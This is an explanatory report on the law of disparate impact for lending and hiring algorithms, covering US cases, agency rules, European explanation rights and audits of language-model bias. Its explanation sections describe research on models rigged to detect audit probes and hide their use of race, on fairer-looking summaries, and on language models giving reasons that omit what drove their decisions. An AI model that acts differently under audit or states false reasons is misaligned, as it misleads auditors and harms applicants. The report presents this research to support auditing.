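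The opinion also conflicts with itself. On the office's account, a lender that adopts M1 to narrow the gap has intentionally discriminated against people from A, but a lender that sees M1 and refuses it has supplied evidence of intentional discrimination against people from B. The first lender might say that it adopted M1 only to avoid liability, as *Ricci* allows. But the office argues that Congress may not pressure employers into racial preferences even when they have a strong basis in evidence, and it doesn't explain whether choosing M1 would be such a preference.

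By custom, federal agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. *Griggs* remains precedent, the 1991 amendments still require the employer to prove business necessity, and workers can sue without the EEOC's support. The opinion will mostly affect which cases the EEOC brings and what it tells employers. A judge could also find the opinion's reasoning persuasive, particularly after *Callais*.

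The opinion covers only Title VII. The office expressly leaves out age discrimination because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect class, so the opinion's reasoning does not apply to the age claim against Workday. The opinion also does not interpret the credit and housing statutes that apply to lenders, although the Justice Department could make the same constitutional argument about them.

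### Claims against Colorado's law, and the FTC's theory of accuracy

Companies and federal agencies have also used this argument against laws written for AI. Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026, bringing six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Its main complaint concerned speech. It argued that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026).

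The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and by exempting some discrimination designed to advance diversity. The objection to the exemption is narrower and probably stronger, since a court could strike down an exemption that favours some groups and leave the rest of the act alone. The objection to disparate-impact duties would apply just as well to Title VII, and would be hard to reconcile with *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court warned that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants towards quotas. It also said that housing authorities may keep race in mind when choosing race-neutral ways to reduce segregation.

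No court has ruled on these claims. On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which the attorney general would not enforce the act until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), by the law firm McDermott. On 14 May, Colorado replaced the act with a law that relies on notices to consumers and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The change removes the main target of the equal-protection claim, although McDermott expected xAI and the department to challenge the new law too.

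The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a different theory, based on consumer protection. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published as a proposal on 7 July, applies the federal ban on deceptive business practices to companies that sell AI. The commission argues that customers expect an AI system to try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers the system towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's act appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

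The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the theory's limits in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The commission is concerned with deliberate steering and does not count ordinary errors as deception. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what people expect. A line buried in the terms of service may not be enough, and a company can't defend an undisclosed distortion by saying state law required it.

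The theory barely applies to the lender's models. M1 decides 75% of applications correctly, the same as M0, so a vendor could truthfully sell M1 as its most accurate model. M2 is 0.4 percentage points less accurate, and under the proposal a vendor would be wise to disclose that. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of health supports the center's point, because a less racially biased target also came closer to what the hospitals wanted to know.

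The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it would be policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. The public comment period closed on 31 July.

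### Three ways to use group data

A lender can use data on race to decide about an applicant, to train a model, or only to compare models it has already trained, and a court could treat these uses very differently.

| Use of group data | Example | Two applicants with the same record, one from A and one from B | Under *Ricci*, if the lender acts before anyone applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Approve people from A up to a predicted risk of 10%, and people from B up to 15% | Can get different decisions | Disparate treatment |
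| Training | Add a penalty for the gap between groups | Get the same decision | Disputed |
| Comparing | Train M0 and M1 with different seeds and choose M1 | Get the same decision | Probably lawful design |

Separate cutoffs are the easy case, because group membership alone can change the decision. An applicant with a predicted risk of 12% would get a loan in group B but not in group A. In 1991, Congress banned different cutoffs by race, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. The lender can't rely on *Ricci*, because the employer in that case used one scoring rule for everyone.

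Comparing finished models is much easier to defend. If the lender compares M0 and M1 on old records before launch, nobody has applied, received an approval or relied on M0. This looks like the test design that *Ricci* allows. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that defenders of such a practice should first ask whether it discriminates at all, because starting with an affirmative-action exception concedes that it discriminates against white people. Many human choices go into a model, so an applicant from A is not entitled to the particular choices that produced M0.

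Model multiplicity strengthens Kim's argument. If a different random seed would have given the lender M1 in the first place, the 50 applicants from A who lost out in the switch had been approved only by chance, and the 50 from B had been rejected by chance too.

An older case, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), also supports her. About 25,000 candidates for a police force on Long Island took an exam with 25 sections. After looking at the results, the designers scored only nine sections, a combination that was valid for the job and had less impact on minority candidates. A federal appeals court held that this was not disparate treatment, because the county had scored everyone in the same way. Choosing sections after the exam is very similar to choosing M1 after training. But the trial court in *Ricci* relied on *Hayden* when it ruled for New Haven, and the Supreme Court reversed that result,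 so it is unclear how much of *Hayden* survives.

The timing matters more than the method here. Suppose the lender had already told 600 people from A that M0 approved them, then saw the gap, withdrew the decisions and ran M1. That would repeat New Haven's mistake unless the lender had a strong basis in evidence. It might have one, because the ratio of selection rates is 0.67 and the lender can show that M1 is about equally effective, whereas New Haven had no such alternative. The uncertainty about the 50 people from B would weaken that evidence. If the lender had found only M2, which would cost it 8% of its earnings, a court that required equal effectiveness would probably rule against it.

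Replacing M0 for next year's applicants falls between these cases. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), an appeals court rejected the claim of a white officer who had ranked highly on a promotion exam that the department later replaced. But the city had not thrown out the old results because of the race of those who did well, and a lender that switched to M1 to narrow a gap could not make that claim.

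Lawyers disagree most about training with group data. One technique includes group in training and then gives every applicant the same value for it. In the two-postcode example, this changes the predicted risk from 24% in North and 36% in South to 30% in both if default depends on group alone, but leaves the predictions unchanged if default depends on the postcode.

Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie defended this kind of procedure in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020). They argued that the Constitution should permit it because the developer uses race to remove its influence on the prediction. Using records from New York City's pretrial system, they found that their method would lead to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than commonly used algorithms would. An applicant from A in North, whose predicted risk rises from 24% to 30%, could object that the lender gave up a useful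 predictor because of race. Yang and Dobbie would answer that the postcode predicted default only by standing in for race. That answer is good in a two-postcode example, but it is harder to prove in a real model because Gillis found that such corrections are unstable with many correlated inputs.

A fairness penalty is more open to legal challenge, because the developer uses it to narrow the gap whatever the cause. It might push the model to ignore the higher risk in South even when a factory closure explains that risk. Everyone in South benefits, including the 200 applicants from A who live there, so the finished model still treats people with the same record alike. But a plaintiff could call this racial balancing by proxy.

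Lenders' lawyers often approve comparing trained models to find one with a smaller gap but forbid penalising the gap during training, yet both methods can produce the same model. If both produced M1, the same 50 people from A would lose their loans, and in both cases the lender would have wanted to narrow the gap. The better reason to distinguish them is that ordinary training produces only models the lender could have adopted without looking at race, whereas a strong penalty can produce models that nobody would build except to narrow the gap. This difference shrinks as the lender trains more candidates, because searching thousands of models for the smallest gap is itself a form of optimisation.

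Other scholars defend training with group data even if it counts as discrimination. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), argued that voluntary use should survive *Ricci* and the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores, and that some government uses should survive strict scrutiny. He draws on older Supreme Court decisions that allowed voluntary affirmative action by employers. The Office of Legal Counsel notes arguments that later decisions have undermined these, and Bent wrote before the Court ruled against Harvard.

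Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), were more pessimistic about the admissions cases, which already disfavoured fixed numerical weights for race. They relied instead on government contracting cases, which allow numerical adjustments to remedy an institution's own past discrimination. This argument has held up better because the Court still accepts remedies for specific, identified violations, but it would help few lenders. To close ten points of its 20-point gap on this ground, a lender would need evidence that its own past discrimination caused those ten points, and publishing that evidence would invite other lawsuits.

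### The Montgomery County schools case

The Supreme Court may soon decide part of this dispute. Montgomery County, Maryland, runs selective programmes in four middle schools, and Asian American pupils once held nearly half the places. After a consultant reported racial disparities, the district changed its admissions criteria in 2017. The changes included comparing pupils' test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. The Asian American share of invitations to one school's science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by the Association for Education Fairness, a parents' group. The group says the district meant to reduce that share.

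During the pandemic, the district replaced this process with a lottery. To enter, a pupil has to score in the 85th percentile or higher, again compared with pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. The parents calculate that the maths requirement for the science lottery is equivalent to the 93rd percentile of the whole district for pupils at the lowest-poverty schools and the 60th for pupils at the highest-poverty schools.

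The district denies any racial purpose. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the Montgomery County Board of Education says it adopted the lottery because it could not safely hold an in-person exam. It adds that the draw is random and that every qualifying pupil receives advanced teaching, either in a selective programme or at a local school.

The parents lost because Asian American pupils' share of places had not fallen below their share of applicants. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, requires proof of such a shortfall, as does the First Circuit in New England, but the appeals courts covering New York and Philadelphia do not. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the Fourth Circuit's approach would allow deliberate discrimination against Asian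 Americans and other minorities. His wife represented the parents in an earlier case that established that approach.

The parents asked the Supreme Court whether a challenger must show any disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. The docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that on 19 October the justices agreed to decide the narrower question of whether a challenger must show an aggregate disparate impact on the targeted group relative to its share of the applicant pool. The parents' brief is due on 10 December and the district's on 19 January 2027, so a ruling would ordinarily come by early July.

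The answer could matter a great deal to a public agency that chose M1. Group A makes up 50% of the applicants and would receive 55% of the approvals under M1, or 52% under M2. If the Court keeps the Fourth Circuit's benchmark, applicants from A could not challenge either model under the Equal Protection Clause, even if the agency had openly set out to reduce their share. They could bring that challenge only against a model that gave A less than 50% of the approvals.

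If the Court rejects the benchmark, it could compare approvals before and after the change, as the trial judge in Montgomery County first did with admissions. By that measure, M1 cuts A's share of approvals from 60% to 55%. The Court could instead let one refused applicant sue without any figures for the group. In either case, the agency would have to defend its purpose, and the challenger's best evidence would be the log of the agency's search, which would record the gap beside each candidate model.

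Rejecting the benchmark would not settle whether wanting a smaller gap is a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court required a challenger to show that the government acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. An agency could say that it wanted more creditworthy people from B to get loans and accepted the effect on A. But Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas have described a similar school policy in Boston as racial balancing by another name. If a majority adopted that view, a public agency would need a compelling reason to choose M1 over M0, even if their errors were equal. Judges could also apply that account of purpose to disparate-treatment claims against private lenders under the statutes that cover them.

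## Reasons given to the person and reasons given by language models

Suppose the lender has shown that M0 serves a real need, predicts repayment for both groups, and is at least as good as any available model. An applicant from B with a predicted risk of 12% is still refused and can't learn why from that evidence. The statistics justify the rule because refusing people above the 10% threshold avoids losses on average, but a reason for refusing one person has to refer to that person's own record.

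A lender can give one kind of justification without the other. It could give all 600 people it refuses in B a true reason, such as the length of their credit history, without any of them learning that M0 refuses 60% of B and 40% of A. It could also justify that gap in court after giving one of those people a false reason.

In the United States, the CFPB's manual for federal bank examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), leaves out disparate impact but keeps the lender's duty to give each refused applicant specific reasons.

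### What a refused borrower can ask for

An American lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the lender followed its internal standards.

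The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. More than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough.
- It must name a factor even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. A lender that used browser data would have to name the browser, whether or not anyone could explain the pattern.
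- If a model and then a loan officer assess an application, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the commentary requires them for any credit scoring system. Colorado's 2026 law also requires explanations.

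### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Court of Justice set out the European duty to explain automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached its assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

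The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that people can contest the decision. A formula or a description of every step does not satisfy the duty, because most people could not use either one. The company must still provide an explanation when its model is complicated. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

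An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Court's ruling does not give customers all of this. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

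An applicant may therefore have to rely on an official to check the explanation. That is a weakness, because the customer in this case had received information that the referring court thought was wrong. Neither the American nor the European duty requires a lender to tell applicants how it treated anyone else, so the reasons it gives will rarely reveal a gap between groups.

### Two true explanations of one refusal

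The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a credit score. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, measured against either applicants who just passed or all applicants. Suppose the lender replaces M0 with a simple scorecard that adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 100.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
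|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 19 | 9 | 23 | 13 |
| Debts compared with income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 36 | None | 35 | None |
| Total | 80 | 101 | | 99 | |

The applicant's main problem is the postcode when they are compared with people who just passed, and the length of their credit history when they are compared with everyone. Both answers are true, and both methods comply with the commentary. A notice with several reasons would include both factors here. With hundreds of inputs, though, the two methods could produce quite different lists of four reasons, and only one list might include the input that an applicant from B would want to challenge.

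M0 has no points to compare, because its decision trees combine inputs. A feature-attribution method divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. Suppose the applicant lives in South and has a short credit history, and the reference is a person in North with a long one. M0 gives these risks:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
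| North | 5% | 9% |
| South | 6% | 12% |

The method divides seven percentage points between the postcode and the credit history. Changing the postcode first adds one point, and then changing the history adds six. In the opposite order, the history adds four points and the postcode adds three. Averaging the two orders gives five points to the history and two to the postcode. These averages are called Shapley values. When there are many inputs, the software estimates them by sampling some of the possible orders.

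A counterfactual explanation, the kind the European Court of Justice suggested, instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Here, the applicant would have got the loan with either a long credit history (6%) or an address in North (9%). A lender that reported only the credit history would be telling the truth, but the applicant would not learn that a different address would also have reversed the decision. An auditor should therefore ask for every change that would have reversed the decision on its own, rather than let the lender pick one.

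### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

Explanation methods leave even an honest lender some choice, and a dishonest lender can manipulate them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on two popular attribution methods. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one person. Both run the model on many altered copies of an application, and these often look unlike any real application, such as one that pairs a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

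The researchers trained a detector to recognise altered copies of real cases. Their program used race to decide real cases and switched to harmless features whenever the detector found an altered copy. The explanations from LIME and SHAP then often pointed to the harmless features rather than race. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

Another trick is to publish a simple summary of the model that is fairer than the model itself. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows how to search for such summaries automatically. M0, for example, approves 600 people from one group and 400 from the other. A summary rule that approved 500 from each could still agree with M0 on 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants, so the lender could advertise a summary that is 90% accurate and has no gap in approvals.

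Both tricks fail if the auditor tests the model on real applications. Comparing the summary's selection rates with M0's would immediately reveal the gap missing from the summary. Postcode changes would also be much harder to detect if the auditor made them on real applications and kept the other details plausible. An applicant who receives only a letter can't run either test.

### Language models that judge people

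A language model can read a credit application and write a paragraph about why it recommends a refusal. American credit rules classify any method that fails their technical standards for scoring systems as "judgmental", the category for a loan officer's personal assessment. Many lenders' language models would probably fall into this category. The reasons given for a refusal must then relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but with a language model there may be no such person. A court would have to determine whether the model's paragraph describes what produced the decision.

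Auditors first need to know whether language models treat people differently. Most use a method from labour economics in which researchers send employers similar CVs under different names and count the replies. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, added names that suggested a race and sex, and had GPT-3.5 score each CV from 0 to 100.

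Women scored about 0.45 points higher than men, and Black candidates scored only about 0.07 lower than white ones. That small average concealed a larger difference:

| Compared with white men | Score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35% of all candidates scored at least 80. If white men passed at that rate, Black men would pass at 33.6%, a ratio of 0.96, so the four-fifths guideline would not flag the difference. But the researchers assigned names at random, so the difference is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, for which the four-fifths guideline is the wrong test. The researchers later extended the study to five models. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports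 that all five favoured women and most scored Black men lower than white men.

### Realistic prompts and the form of the test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model that passes a simple audit can still fail a realistic one. They gave models real CVs with different names and told them in four different ways not to discriminate. With short, generic prompts, this kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. When they added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

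The effects were hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's company description and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The top-10% test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. Removing names did not solve the problem, because models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group at a historically Black college.

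Editing the models worked better than instructing them. The researchers recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for text about people of different races and sexes, and used the difference between the groups' averages as a direction for each characteristic. Whenever a model read a CV, they shifted its activations along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, which commercial providers usually do not offer.

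Newer audits suggest that the direction of bias changes between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points, a 2024 OpenAI model favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and OpenAI's 2026 model showed no detectable racial gap. Models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap by sex.

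GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points in this audit, whereas An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. One likely reason is that the two audits used different CVs and asked the model for different things. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that supports this explanation. They varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

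Some tests create a gap between groups through their design. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models choose between paired CVs 41,717 times. The selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths guideline, but the forced-choice format and the order of the CVs caused it. For example, a model that always picked the first CV would produce that ratio if the auditor put one group first in 72% of the pairs. An auditor should show each pair in both orders and allow a tie.

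Audits of a model's general behaviour are therefore weak evidence about a particular employer's use of it. Workday's customers, for example, would need to run tests with their own prompts, job descriptions and answer format, and repeat those tests whenever the provider updated the model.

### When treating everyone alike is wrong

A name should not affect a loan or a job, so any difference in treatment counts as a fault in these audits. But the law sometimes requires different treatment. An employer may have to adjust a job for a disabled applicant, and a doctor has to consider pregnancy before prescribing some drugs. In Tussman and tenBroek's terms, a person's sex or disability is sometimes relevant to the purpose of the rule, and a model that ignores it in those cases will fit that purpose badly.

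*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise when a group difference matters, using 16,000 questions across eight scenarios. It separates factual questions, whose answers people can look up, from questions that depend on moral judgements users may dispute. The first kind includes the American draft, which applies to men and not women, and the second includes whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist does more harm than calling a girl one. Across ten models, the researchers found that this ability is distinct from what ordinary fairness tests measure, and that existing ways of reducing bias may make it worse.

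*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups but default to the easier rule of treating everyone alike. Its method has the model identify those differences before deciding, and it beat single-step methods on four benchmarks with ten models. This could backfire in hiring, because asking a model to look for relevant differences between men and women may encourage it to find some where none exist. Employers should probably use the method only where a lawyer or doctor has already established that a difference matters, and an auditor should test whether the model ignores irrelevant traits and responds to relevant ones.

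### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

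In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and checked whether its answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably did not depend on the reasoning. Answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

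Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to the prompts of general knowledge questions and found that reasoning models described a cue's influence much more reliably than other models did. But reasoning models can still leave out such influences most of the time. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used a similar test and counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

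*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than older ones but still not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. An auditor could test a model used in lending by asking it whether applicant 1 is a safer borrower than applicant 2, and then asking the reverse. If the model answered "yes" to both, at least one of its explanations would be wrong.

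*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. A model can describe some influences accurately while leaving out an important one. A good result on exam questions therefore does not establish that a model will explain its hiring decisions accurately.

The hiring evidence is worse than the exam evidence. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations their models gave in biased settings and found no mention of race or sex. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates for interview by 10 to 11 percentage points. Changing the race or sex signaled on the CV reversed the model's decision in 63 cases, and its reasoning mentioned neither in any of them. If those cases are representative, the true rate of mentions is probably below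 5%. The researchers suggest that a difficult problem may force a model to work through the steps it writes down, while in CV screening it can easily produce a plausible justification whatever caused the decision.

### How much weight a model's explanation deserves

A model's explanation is much stronger evidence about whether race affected a decision when it mentions race than when it doesn't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant's name affected a refusal. Suppose also that the model mentions the name 25% of the time when the name affected the decision and 1% of the time when it didn't. If the explanation mentions the name, the chance rises to about 74%, but if it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 8%. If the model never mentions the name, as in the 63 hiring cases, an explanation that omits it leaves the chance at 10%. An employer should not be able to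 defend a decision by pointing out that the model's reasons were neutral.

The explanation is still useful, because an auditor can test it. If the model writes that an applicant has too little management experience, the auditor can add more to the CV and run it again. If the model still rejects the applicant, the stated reason was false or incomplete. The auditor can then restore the original CV and change only the name to check whether the name affects the decision. Each version needs several runs, since many language models include some randomness and a borderline decision may change by chance.

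A false reason can also have legal consequences of its own. An American lender that sends one has broken its duty to describe accurately the factors it considered. In employment cases, the Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that a jury may infer discrimination if the employer's explanation is false and the worker has made an initial case of discrimination. Courts developed that rule for human managers, who also give reasons that don't match their motives. But a manager can't consider the same CV again under a different name without remembering the first one. Repeating the decision with a language model takes little effort, as long as the employer has kept the prompt, the application and access to the same version of the model. If the employer kept none of these, a court should give the model's written reasons very little weight.

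## Audit and explanation duties in current law

Few laws require a lender to measure M0's gap, look for proxies or search for alternatives, so a lender that does this work could keep all the results to itself. The rules now in force or due to start can require a company to measure the gap between groups, justify it, look for a less discriminatory alternative, or explain a decision to the person it affects. Most rules impose only one or two of these four duties.

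| Rule | Measure the gap | Justify the gap | Look for alternatives | Explain the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US employment) | No general duty | Employer, once a worker proves the gap | Worker must offer one | No |
| Fair Housing Act (US) | No | Landlord or mortgage lender, once a challenger proves the gap | Usually the challenger | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | No | Not on the CFPB's 2026 reading | Not on the CFPB's 2026 reading | Yes, with specific reasons |
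| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, within a year before use | No | No | Notice that a tool is in use |
| California employment rules | Voluntary, but testing counts as evidence | Employer | Worker may offer one | No |
| New Jersey rules | No fixed duty, but failing to test a hiring tool is a risk | Employer, landlord or home lender | Landlords and home lenders must; elsewhere the challenger | No |
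| Texas AI act | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 2027) | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Developer must examine data for bias | Left to discrimination law | No | Yes |
| UK Equality Act | Public bodies must consider effects on groups | Yes | Part of the justification | No |
| Dutch risk-profiling framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not its subject |

### The federal withdrawal in the United States

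Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give enforcing it low priority and to review their regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so its effect in each field depends on how much of the protection against disparate impact rests on agency rules rather than on statutes or court rulings.

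The largest loss of disparate impact protection is under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including most hospitals, schools and transport agencies. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. That left disparate impact to federal agencies' own regulations, which they have been removing. The Justice Department removed its disparate impact rules on 10 December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department removed its provisions on 24 July in a rule that took effect at once, without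 a public comment period (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, 2026).

Title VI would now be of little help to patients who objected to software like the program that ranked them by cost instead of illness, unless they could show intentional discrimination. Otherwise, they would need another statute or a state regulator.

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since 1977 it had recorded that Congress meant an "effects test" to apply to lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test and states that the act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged, effective 21 July 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide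 who qualifies for a special-purpose credit programme. Some lenders had used these programmes to reach groups with poor access to loans.

The bureau argues from the act's text that it does not cover disparate impact. The act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on certain grounds, but it lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it read disparate impact into employment and housing law. The legislative history supports the opposite reading. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee wrote that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading, but a court that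 gives most weight to the statute's words could well do so.

The rule formalised the bureau's existing practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Lenders who searched for fairer models mainly because examiners expected it therefore have much less reason to continue.

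In January, the federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the test to the courts. HUD did not call such claims invalid and maintained that the change would not affect anyone's rights. In August, HUD (2026) added Title VI changes to the proposal and reopened it for 60 days of comment, and it does not appear to have issued a final rule since. If HUD finalizes the deletion, it would remove the regulation's allocation of burdens and the basis for HUD's 2023 view that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. A mortgage lender arguing about M2, which costs 8% of earnings, would then have to rely on older cases to persuade each court.

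The Federal Trade Commission went furthest. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, dated 7 August 2026, it renounced disparate-impact claims in every context and all discrimination claims under Section 5, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A case like the one against Rite Aid would presumably have to rest on the harm that false matches did to shoppers, without a separate claim that the harm fell mostly on some groups.

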